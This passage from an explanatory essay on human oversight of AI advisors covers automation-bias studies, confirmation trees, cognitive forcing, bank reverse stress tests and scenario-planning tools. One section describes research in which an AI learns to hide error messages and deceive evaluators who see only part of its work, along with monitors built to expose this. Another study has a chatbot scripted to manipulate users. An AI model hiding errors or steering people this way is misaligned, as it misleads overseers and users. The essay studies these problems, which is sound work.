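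| Questions | No help | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Recognising unsafe plans is the closest measure of foresight, because it requires a person to anticipate what a plan would cause. At the observed rates, groups without help would miss 103 of 1,000 unsafe plans, and groups with candidate answers would miss 188. People with help also did better on safe plans, so they were more inclined to call any plan safe. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and don't establish that the help caused the differences. Asking people to record their own judgement first might preserve some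 of their corrections.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, but there was no sign of the drop that Shi and colleagues found. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing court judgments in debt cases. Reviewers who used it made 47–62% fewer errors on three of the requirements they checked, with no evidence that they caught fewer of the cases they were looking for. However, they worked from a fixed list of requirements, so they didn't have to think of what to check.

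All three experiments relied on an answer key, so none could count a danger that was missing from the key.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator can also misjudge an AI because she can't see what it has already done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an early mathematical account of this problem. In its example, an AI installs software for a user who sees only a log, and the AI can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user can't tell whether the AI never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

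Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −10. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a log with no error message hides a failure, she values that log at −2 on average. She prefers it to a log that shows an error, so her feedback teaches the AI to hide errors. Her feedback stops rewarding this only if she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

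Lang and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If the AI that looks best to evaluators isn't truly the best, then compared with a truly optimal AI, it must make people overestimate its work more, give up real value so that they underestimate it less (for instance, by filling the log with details nobody wants), or do both.

Knowing exactly what the user believes doesn't always solve this. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI had switched off error messages, so the user's ratings can't show how much she minds the AI switching them off. Likewise, the reservoir official's ratings can't show how much she cares about the village if nothing she sees depends on what happens to it. Lang and colleagues left out cases where the AI reports the results, such as an investment manager that falsely assures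 clients their money is growing. An AI advisor that describes the effects of its own recommendations would be such a case.

Later work has tried to correct the feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that, in the simplest case, developers should train the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. A reward model trained on the full record may learn that hidden errors earn high ratings. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that reads everything the AI did and tries to expose deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's accusations and penalises the AI if it confirms them. The monitor gains points for correct accusations and loses points for false accusations or missed deception.

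Li and colleagues prove that this can still produce an honest AI and an honest monitor if the verifier's errors are less than half the points at stake and the penalties outweigh the gains from deception. In tests with small language models, their method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing and by 39.8% at completing shopping tasks without deception. The method should help when the evidence is in the record and the evaluator has no time to read it.

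### Who checks a world model for missing variables?

Another approach is to state what might happen before trusting the AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a property the AI must have, such as never causing a death, and the verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the AI has that property. People can examine and approve an explicit world model, whereas nobody writes down the expectations behind an ordinary rating.

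The world model should include all the potential future effects that matter to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. This is a reasonable standard, but a modeller can't include an embankment she has never heard of. If the model omits the embankment, the verifier could correctly prove that a dangerous schedule is safe in the model. The proposal also recommends cautious assumptions where feasible. If the modeller knew about the embankment but not its strength, she could assume that it fails whenever the river is high.

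Scientist AI, a proposal led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, relies less on a modeller's list. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a guardrail on AI agents. The system learns its world model from data, so nobody writes or approves the model line by line. People can instead audit the rules for using its predictions.

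In the version that Bengio and colleagues describe, the guardrail blocks an action if it raises the predicted odds of harm by more than a set amount. If the limit is a doubling of the odds, the guardrail would block a release schedule predicted to raise the chance of a drowning from 1% to 3%, which roughly triples the odds. If the system lacks information about the embankment, it might predict a rise to only 1.2% and allow the schedule.

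This design has an advantage over the reservoir official's tool because its guardrail can predict a broad harm, such as anyone drowning, without someone first having to think of the embankment. The system also treats most documents as claims by particular people. If a villager had written a letter about the soft embankment, the system would record that she made the claim and estimate how likely she was to be right. A separate component suggests facts that might be relevant. But if nobody wrote such a letter, the system may have no relevant data, and Bengio and colleagues' safety proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data.

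A good accuracy record wouldn't establish safety either, as Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of the field. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. As with the merger traders, such checks help only if the verifiers don't leave out the same things as the predictor.

The verifier in guaranteed safe AI checks the AI against a model, and the guardrail in Scientist AI checks actions against a predictor. Neither checks whether the model or predictor matches the actual valley. The people who approve the model or choose its data have to do that, and nobody seems to have measured how often they would notice a missing embankment.

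## Does it help to judge before seeing the AI's answer?

People in Shi and colleagues' study corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when they could see its answers. An obvious remedy is to ask people for an unaided judgement, recorded before they see the AI's output. It is less obvious what should happen when the two disagree, since the same person could reconsider or somebody else could decide.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined what happens when somebody else decides. Their "hybrid confirmation tree" has three steps:

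1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, another person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

They compared the tree with ordinary advice, in which one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final choice. The comparison used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In those experiments, dermatologists judged skin lesions, endoscopists judged growths seen during colonoscopies, and members of the public judged headlines, product reviews, possible deepfakes and whether offenders would be rearrested.

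The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree rather than having people use it. They took answers that people had given without AI, paired each person with the others who had judged the same case, and worked out what the tree would have decided. This is a reasonable way to estimate the tree's accuracy, because the procedure needs only separate answers. But it can't show how people would behave when using the tree. Someone who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement might take less care.

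The tree also uses more labour. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases according to the main results, although the lowest rate is 20% in a supplementary table. Ordinary AI advice involved no tie-breaker, so part of the tree's advantage may come from consulting more people. The advantage also depended on the tie-breaker's accuracy. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people of middling accuracy did 9.7 points better in the tree than with AI advice if the tie-breaker was from the most accurate third, but 3.3 points worse if the tie-breaker was from the least accurate third.

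### When the AI was wrong

The tree did badly in the cases that matter most for oversight, those in which the AI was wrong. In those cases it was 11.89 points less accurate than ordinary advice and 17.19 points less accurate than people with no AI. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

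The difference comes from how each design settles disagreements. The table shows how often the final answer was correct after a person and the AI disagreed.

| Design | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice (the same person decides) | 34% | 80% |
| Tree (a tie-breaker decides) | 71% | 47% |

People rejected 80% of the wrong advice, but they also rejected 66% of the correct advice, so much of the 80% reflects a general reluctance to take advice rather than skill at spotting bad advice. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, which measures how well someone tells good advice from bad, regardless of how willing they are to take advice in general. The measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of correct advice a person accepts, F is the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve.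 Accepting 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice gives a d′ of about 0.4. A d′ of zero would mean no ability to tell them apart, and accepting 84% of correct advice and 16% of wrong advice would give a d′ of about 2.

Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, but they rejected only 47% of the wrong AI answers, probably because many cases that fool an AI also fool people. Keeping judgements separate stops one from influencing the other, but both can still be wrong in the same way, as the merger traders found with their databases. When the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the tree accepts their answer without calling a tie-breaker. This happened in about 10% of all cases, since the AI was wrong in 23% and the person disagreed with its wrong answer in 13%.

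Which design is better therefore depends on how often the AI errs and how much harm a missed error does. Suppose an AI has approved 1,000 release schedules for a reservoir, and the accuracy gaps that Berger and colleagues measured apply at any level of AI accuracy. A human overseer can err by rejecting a sound schedule, when the AI is right, or by approving a dangerous one, when it is wrong.

| AI accuracy | Fewer sound schedules rejected with the tree | More dangerous schedules approved with the tree | Cost ratio at which the designs tie |
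|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52 | 59 | 0.9 |
| 77% | 80 | 27 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 94 | 12 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 99 | 6 | 16.6 |

The last column gives the break-even ratio of the cost of approving a dangerous schedule to the cost of rejecting a sound one. If the actual ratio is higher, ordinary advice is better than the tree. If rejecting a sound schedule wastes $1 million of water and approving a dangerous one causes $10 million of flood damage, then with an AI that is right 77% of the time, the tree saves $80 million of water but adds about $270 million of damage. At 95% accuracy, it saves $99 million and adds about $60 million. If a dangerous schedule would cost $200 million, as the embankment breach would, the tree would be worthwhile only if the AI were right more than 99.5% of the time.

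These figures are rough, since people would probably rely more on a 95% accurate AI than on a 77% accurate one. But they show that a design can have the best average accuracy and still be the wrong choice for an overseer whose main job is to catch rare, serious errors.

### Making the same person commit first

A cheaper option is to have one person decide, see the AI's answer and then reconsider. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step added at the moment of decision to interrupt quick, habitual thinking. Clinicians have long used others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

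Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these steps on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The AI was simulated and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

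On questions the AI got wrong, people working without it chose the right ingredient 49% of the time. That fell to 8% when people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and to 27% with cognitive forcing, so forcing prevented a bit less than half of the drop. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as with immediate advice (56%), and both were higher than without AI (42%).

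The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's answer works better than just waiting for it. People who enjoy thinking hard tended to benefit more from forcing, which is a problem for an institution that can't choose its overseers by personality.

Later experiments have given mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested showing people only part of the AI's explanation to get them to think through the rest. The experiments involved 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

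Forcing people to respond in writing also did not significantly help in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them. With no warning, people followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. A brief warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, people followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from having no warning. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

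Neither experiment is an exact replication, since neither made people record a decision before seeing the AI's. The meal experiment is still the closest test of that step, and in it people who had committed to a correct answer could still be persuaded to abandon it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects to the whole approach. It argues that withholding a recommendation makes people look for options but does little to help them find any, and that the information they then receive still concerns the option the AI chose.

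### Advice that comments, points or prescribes

An AI can also respond to a person's reasoning instead of offering its own answer. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, built two assistants for a simulated market with 31 investment funds. One recommended trades when the user clicked a button. The other asked users to write down their plan and reasons, then commented on possible gaps. All 21 participants used both.

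People looked at an average of 19.67 funds with the commenting assistant and 12.86 with the recommending one. Most of this difference probably came from having to write a plan, which took more than eight minutes. After the comments arrived, people started trading in under two minutes. The commenting group also spent about twice as long on the whole task. The sample was small and the researchers reported only descriptive statistics, so this is weak evidence that committing to reasons as well as an answer may widen a person's search.

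The comments themselves seem to have added less. Only 52% of participants said the commenting assistant gave them new insights, compared with 67% for the recommending one. One participant wished the commenting assistant were "less stuck in my way of doing things". People who had already worked out a detailed plan also tended to dismiss the comments, a drawback of judging first that accuracy scores don't capture. An assistant commenting on the reservoir official's reasoning might find a flaw in her estimate of summer demand, but if she had never heard of the embankment, nothing in her reasoning would lead the assistant to it.

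Looking at less information can be sensible, even when it leads to more wrong decisions. Suppose an embankment is equally likely to be sound or soft, a wrong decision about it costs $10 million, and an engineer can find out which it is for $3 million. Without advice, guessing would cost $5 million on average, so the official pays the engineer and always decides correctly. Then she gets an AI that is right 75% of the time. Following it costs $2.5 million on average, so she skips the inspection. This saves money on average, but the village is less safe because a quarter of her decisions are now wrong.

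*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models this effect mathematically. It assumes that people can buy any amount of information, at a price that depends on how much it changes their beliefs, whereas the engineer charges a fixed fee. Under that assumption, advice can never make decisions worse on average when the world has only two possible states, but it can when there are more. Berger and colleagues' datasets all reduce to two answers, such as malignant or benign, so experiments like theirs may miss some of the harm that advice does by changing what people look up.

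An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, suggests that people don't necessarily think better when an AI prescribes less. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases on which the AI's advice was often poor. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

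| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, though no format differed significantly from having no advice. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often improved on it by choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. Lists of options to avoid sometimes did harm. When a list wrongly warned against good treatments, the share choosing a treatment on it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

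Sivaraman and colleagues think physicians took a second look at the patient when a recommendation clashed with their own view. Only seven participants wrote anything like this, but five of them had seen a single recommendation. A bad recommendation may therefore be a useful starting point when the right answer is close to it. That was true of treatments on a grid of fluids and drugs, but the official would not be reminded of an embankment by making small adjustments to a release schedule.

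Chess offers a cleaner comparison between telling people what to do and pointing out a problem. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 players, 36 of them titled masters. At critical moments, an AI either revealed the best move or said only that the position was important. Both helped. Revealing the move helped more at that moment, but players did worse on the following moves. Players told only that the position was important played better both then and afterwards. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit from these alerts alone, while weaker players got less.

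The researchers think that being given a move interrupts a player's concentration. The best move may also lead to a position that only a very strong player knows how to handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) found that when an AI could step in only rarely, low- and mid-skill players did better with moves suited to how they would play afterwards than with the theoretically best moves. Under either explanation, correct advice can leave someone in difficulty once it stops.

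Alerts would be a promising design for overseers if the AI could recognise every critical moment. A chess program can, because its input includes the whole board. But the reservoir official's tool would raise no alert about an embankment it doesn't model, and she might be reassured by the lack of one.

### Pilots and the crowded airport

None of the experiments on lists of ideas had an advisor omit a known danger to see who would still think of it. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) did something close to this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator, split into four groups of eight. A system displayed weather, runways, fuel and other information about nearby airports. The first group saw only this information. The second also got recommendations in an emergency. The third got continuous support, meaning hints throughout the flight about possible problems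 at each airport, meant to help them reason forward from the situation to a decision. The fourth got the hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport closed while the pilot was on the way there. The AI recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it didn't account for traffic, and other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it up. Pilots in an earlier focus group had raised this problem unprompted. The researchers told participants that the AI considered only the information in its table. They also encouraged participants to think beyond that information.

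| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The rise from one pilot to six is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). This is fairly direct evidence of a blind spot among working professionals, because similar pilots who saw no recommendation mostly avoided the mistake. Recommendations made the mistake an estimated six times as likely, but the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a 39-fold increase. The smaller increases in the other two groups could easily be chance.

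Of the pilots who got recommendations without hints, two thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. This fits the idea that judging first helps, but pilots who choose to ignore a recommendation may be more careful to begin with.

As a side effect, the hints drew attention to runways that were only slightly wet. The system marked these in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good airport to choose. Pilots without the hints barely mentioned the runways. Many who saw the hints said the runways were fine but the red was hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover. A hint can therefore draw attention towards what the tool measures and away from what it leaves out.

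Several pilots suggested the system show its recommendation only after they had made their own decision. One compared this to how a captain should ask for the first officer's opinion before giving his own. The experiment did not include that version of the system.

### Does unaided skill last?

An unaided judgement is useful only if the person can still make a good one. Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy, which Berger and colleagues cite, linked exposure to AI with a risk that endoscopists lose skill. The study was observational and covered several medical centres. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so changes in patients, staff or workload could also have affected how well they did without it. Noticing a known kind of growth during a colonoscopy is also a different skill from imagining an unfamiliar danger.

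Research on other tasks is mixed. Berger and colleagues cite studies where people who relied on GPS learned their surroundings more slowly and less accurately, and where students who used AI as a crutch learned less. In other studies, people benefited from using AI intermittently, or from attempting a problem themselves before getting help. The benefit of attempting a problem first is some of the better support for judging before seeing the AI's answer, because it concerns what people can do later as well as the immediate decision.

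People can also absorb an AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warnings reduced people's tendency to acquire an AI's biases. If such biases last, a judgement recorded before seeing today's output may still reflect the AI's earlier outputs. After years of using her screen, the reservoir official might start with a blank page and write out the screen's three columns from memory.

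The confirmation tree should give people more practice than ordinary advice, since everyone in it judges without help. But Berger and colleagues assembled it from answers people had already given, so their results can't show whether using it for years would preserve people's skill.

### Separate answers and separate ideas

Almost all of these studies asked people to choose from a fixed set of answers. The meals came with lists of about ten ingredients, the investors had 31 funds, the physicians had a grid of treatments, and the chess players had the legal moves. Even the pilots, who were free to think of reasons that weren't on the screen, chose among airports. Recording a person's judgement first in such a study shows which answer they would have given without the AI, but not which outcomes they would have imagined.

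A different design may work best when the task is to imagine outcomes. Suppose one official in ten has heard about the soft embankment, and the AI approves a schedule that would strain it. Under ordinary advice, an official who knows about the embankment might stick to her objection 80% of the time, as people with correct answers did in Berger and colleagues' data, so officials would block the schedule in 8% of cases. In the tree, her objection goes to a colleague, who also has a one-in-ten chance of knowing about the embankment, so the two of them would block it in 1% of cases. Breaking ties by vote works when most people have a fair chance of being right, but it usually overrules the few people who know about a danger that others don't.

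The result would change if the official could pass on her reason along with her verdict. In the tree, "unsafe" is only one vote against another, but a colleague could check the claim that "the embankment is soft" by telephoning the village. If two officials separately listed the dangers they could think of, and every danger on either list were checked, they would catch this danger in 19% of cases. None of these experiments asked people to write such lists before seeing the AI's output.

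## What can institutions do to find outcomes the tool omits?

A list of dangers is limited by what the people writing it can remember. An official asked what could go wrong with a release schedule has to search through everything that might happen, and the figures on her screen will probably guide her search. Banks use a method that starts with the damage instead.

### Working backwards from a failure

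A reverse stress test starts with a loss and looks for scenarios that would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a scenario. The Basel Committee lists reverse stress tests among the practices for banks because they help identify scenarios that could threaten a bank's resilience. The committee first called for them soon after the 2008 crisis, as Risk.net reported in *Basel releases stress-testing guidance*.

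The reservoir official could run one like this:

1. She picks a failure she couldn't accept, such as a flood in the village, and assumes it has happened.
2. She writes down every way it could have come about, and then what could have caused each of those.
3. For each cause, she checks whether the advisor's simulation could have produced it in any run, and whether her screen would have shown it.
4. Where the answer is no, she gets the information from somewhere else. Then she has the cause added to the model or allows for it by hand.

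The third step might look like this:

| How the village flooded | Could the tool have warned her? | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The river rose over its banks | Yes, the screen shows the river level | Use the forecast |
| The embankment gave way | No, the model has no embankment | Call the village and send an engineer |
| A release gate jammed open | Only if the chance is at least 5% | Lower the reporting threshold |
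| Water backed up through the drains | The model calculates this, but the screen has no column for it | Ask for the column |

She can do this without having heard about the wet winter. She only needs to know that an embankment stands between the river and the village, which she could learn from a map.

The method depends heavily on which failure she picks. If she starts from a water shortage in August, she never considers the embankment. She could also spoil the second step by running the advisor's simulation until the village floods, because she would find only the floods the simulation can produce.

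The European Central Bank's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes a trial of the method with 110 banks. Each had to invent a geopolitical scenario that would cut its CET1 ratio by at least three percentage points. This ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets. The banks also had to work out how the scenario would affect their cash and daily operations, and how they would respond. They could not assume any new government support.

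The exercise can reveal a weak model when only an extreme scenario would produce the required loss. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and must find a scenario in which it loses about €3 billion. If its model predicts a loss of €500 million for each percentage point that the economy shrinks, a 6% recession is enough. If the model predicts only €100 million per point, the economy would have to shrink by 30%, on the scale of the Great Depression. The ECB points out that such an implausible scenario could mean either that the bank is very safe or that its model isn't sensitive enough to a worsening economy. In an ordinary stress test with a 4% recession, the second model would have predicted a loss of only €400 million, and the bank wouldn't have had to explain why it was so low.

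Most banks translated their scenarios into losses sensibly, but the ECB found several gaps. Some banks' scenarios had no clear connection to the loans and investments that geopolitical events would hit hardest. Several banks showed little strain on their cash despite the large loss of capital, although the two have occurred together in past crises. In their recovery plans, 59% of banks would cut or suspend dividends and 40% would sell portfolios or other assets. Selling assets works less well if many other banks are selling too, which is the feedback that Danielsson and Shin described. The ECB could see how many banks were planning to sell, which no bank could have seen from its own plan alone.

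It is less clear that any bank discovered a danger it had never considered. The ECB had chosen geopolitics as the theme, and banks most often mentioned familiar conflicts, such as the war in Ukraine, trade disputes between China and the United States, and tension over Taiwan. There was also no comparison group of banks that looked for dangers in another way.

Banks can also treat stress tests as a formality. Risk.net's *BoE stability chief calls for stress war games* reported Haldane's complaint that before the 2008 crisis, banks used the tests to manage their regulators rather than their risks, which he called "regulatory camouflage". In a 2017 survey of 54 banks, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory and bank stress testing* found that nearly a fifth still ranked compliance as their first or second aim, while only 10% ranked "risk exploration" that high. One very large bank had 550 people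 working solely on its regulatory stress test.

### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

Institutions can also have somebody else look for outcomes the tool omits. From 2011, American regulators gave banks guidance on this in a document known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need technical knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to have an effect. UBS's auditors seem to have lacked that standing, since nobody followed up their warning that AAA-rated CDOs could suddenly lose their protection.

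The guidance mentions the conflicting incentives of people who build a model and people who check it. It also tells banks to consider whether several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. It does not require a separate department for checking, because the quality of a check depends more on its rigour than on the checkers' place in the organisation.

A reviewer who works separately from the people who built an AI advisor can still miss what they missed. If a reservoir authority hires someone to test its advisor against the sensor records used to build it, she may find errors in the river forecasts, but she won't find an embankment that has no sensors. She needs different data, and she needs to question the assumption that river levels are what matters, which is hard for someone who spent years on the team that made that assumption. A colleague of the builders who grew up in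 a nearby village might do better.

Career incentives are harder to fix. Suppose a reviewer asks for ten inspections at $100,000 each, and nine find nothing. The tenth finds the soft embankment and removes a 3% chance of a $200 million breach. The authority has spent $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $6 million. But the breach probably wouldn't have happened anyway, so her managers may remember her mainly for nine wasted inspections. An employer who wants her to keep looking has to judge her on whether each request was reasonable when she made it.

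The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, so regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's VaR model but not a chatbot that briefs directors on the bank's risks. Banks are supposed to decide for themselves how to control such tools.

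The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) promised in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

Banks that buy a model may not receive its code or data, but under the guidance they should still understand how it works. A list of what the vendor left out of the model, and why, might be more useful than the code for finding omissions.

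### When everyone uses the regulator's scenario

A regulator could look for omissions by designing the stress tests itself, as Haldane proposed, but everyone might then share the regulator's omissions. The Federal Reserve's stress tests help determine how much capital large American banks must hold. In *Math Gone Mad*, Dowd (2014) argues that these tests discourage banks from managing risk in their own ways and expose the whole financial system to blind spots in the Fed's models.

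Dowd gives examples of senior officials who failed to foresee the last financial crisis. In July 2005, an interviewer asked Ben Bernanke, who became the Fed's chairman the next year, what would happen if house prices fell across the country. Bernanke called this "a pretty unlikely possibility" because it had never happened before. Dowd wants Congress to ban regulators from modelling risk and set a simple, conservative capital requirement instead.

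His best evidence for simple rules comes from house prices. American bankers traditionally expected the median home to cost about three times the median income. By late 2004 the ratio was more than four nationally and nearly ten in Los Angeles. A banker could have noticed this without a risk model.

The reservoir authority could adopt a similar rule, such as never keeping the river high for more than a day, whatever the advisor forecasts. That would protect the village even if nobody knew the embankment was soft. But if the embankment was sound, the rule would waste water in every storm. Simple rules also have omissions. For example, if a capital rule treats every dollar of assets the same, a bank can take on riskier loans without holding more capital.

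People who have worked on the Fed's tests see more value in them. Feldberg (2024), a Fed analyst during the first test in 2009, told a congressional committee that it had been "a revelation and a revolution". Until then, supervisors had mostly examined a bank's condition at a single point in time, and the test made them look ahead. He also wanted the tests to use multiple scenarios, which would address part of Dowd's complaint.

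Bank supervisors have moved toward using more varied scenarios. After several American banks failed in 2023, the Fed said it would add exploratory scenarios, according to Patomak Global Partners' *Stress Test Results Keep Risk Management Capabilities in Focus*. The ECB contrasts its reverse stress test, in which each bank wrote its own scenario, with the regular EU-wide test, in which all banks face the same one. The common test is still useful for comparing banks. But more scenarios don't help if the model lacks a relevant variable, as the reservoir simulation does.

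### Pre-mortems, scenario planning and red teams

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. This covers the first two steps of a reverse stress test but not the comparison with the model, so a team might list many causes without noticing which of them its software could never show. The number of causes is also a poor measure of success, because a team can list twenty and still miss one that the software omits.

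Scenario planning produces a few detailed stories about the future instead of a list of outcomes. Its best-known success came at Shell in the early 1970s, when planners described several possible futures, including one in which oil-producing countries restricted supply. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already thought through that kind of disruption. The example is memorable partly because the embargo happened, and we hear much less about companies that prepared for the wrong futures.

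Planners hope the method will counter tunnel vision and the habit of clinging to a first assumption. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the evidence for this as mixed. It also notes that a workshop usually produces only three to five stories, often by combining two uncertain factors. At the reservoir, planners would probably choose rainfall and summer demand. That gives four futures (wet or dry, with high or low demand), none of which includes an embankment failure.

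A red team attacks a plan or system to find its weaknesses, and its instructions affect which ones it finds. If the authority told a red team to make the simulation predict the wrong river level, the team could succeed without ever looking at the embankment, which would be an obvious target if the instruction were to flood the village. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, raise a related concern about automated red teaming of AI systems. They consider it highly effective at finding technical exploits, but it relies on threats defined in advance and often struggles with harms that arise from complex interactions between people.

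### Software that searches for more futures

Polyscene is a program that automates scenario planning. An analyst lists the facts that can change, the events that can change them, the conditions each event requires, and what the people or countries involved want. The program looks for every outcome it can reach within a set number of events and gives one chain of events for each. It rejects chains that break the analyst's rules or fail its criteria for a useful scenario, such as internal consistency. It does not rank futures by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar ones over strange ones.

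For the reservoir, the analyst might include three events: long rain softens the embankment, a release raises the river, and a soft embankment fails if the river is high. The flood requires all three, so the program will find it if it can use three events but not if it can use only two. But if the analyst leaves out the embankment, the program won't find the flood however many events it can use.

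Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on conflicts among six countries, using data about their relations on 1 January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. With up to five events, the program produced eight scenarios, which together included wars between five of the pairs. These included all three wars that broke out among the countries over the next five years. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2% of the time, though anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have done better than random.

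The researchers also tested the program on shipping disruptions. Its scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. These results probably make the program look better than it is. Its starting data came from 2021, but in 2026, when the researchers published their rules for what could happen, they already knew how events had turned out.

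Zhou and colleagues' network of AI agents, which helped teams list more risks, doesn't need an analyst to write the rules. The other teams in that trial also had a starting list, written by AI practitioners. The network builds its list in three stages:

1. A language model plays a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator. Each role names others who affect the system or feel its effects. The new roles do the same, until no new ones appear or the process reaches a limit.
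2. The program links the roles in a "small-world" network, in which related roles form clusters and a few links connect the clusters. The roles then brainstorm risks and pass them along.
3. The program ranks the risks, favouring those from roles with high betweenness centrality, a measure of how often someone sits on the shortest path between two others. In a line of five people, for example, the middle person sits between four pairs, her neighbours between three each, and the people at the ends between none.

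The third stage favours people who connect separate groups because they may see problems that neither group would see alone. In a test on companion chatbots, the risks the network identified scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than those from a single language model, and 0.5 points higher than those from other groups of agents. They were no less plausible or severe.

At the reservoir, such a network might well add farmers, villagers and the people who maintain the embankment. A simulated villager's responses could include a warning that embankments sometimes fail, but not the fact that last winter's rain had softened this one. Zhou and colleagues intend the tool to prepare for consultation with the people affected, not to replace it. The most useful result for the official might be a list of people to call.

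The two programs have different weaknesses, so it may be worth combining them. The analyst could use the network to get suggestions for what to include, then use Polyscene to work through the combinations.

### Would a second AI leave out the same things?

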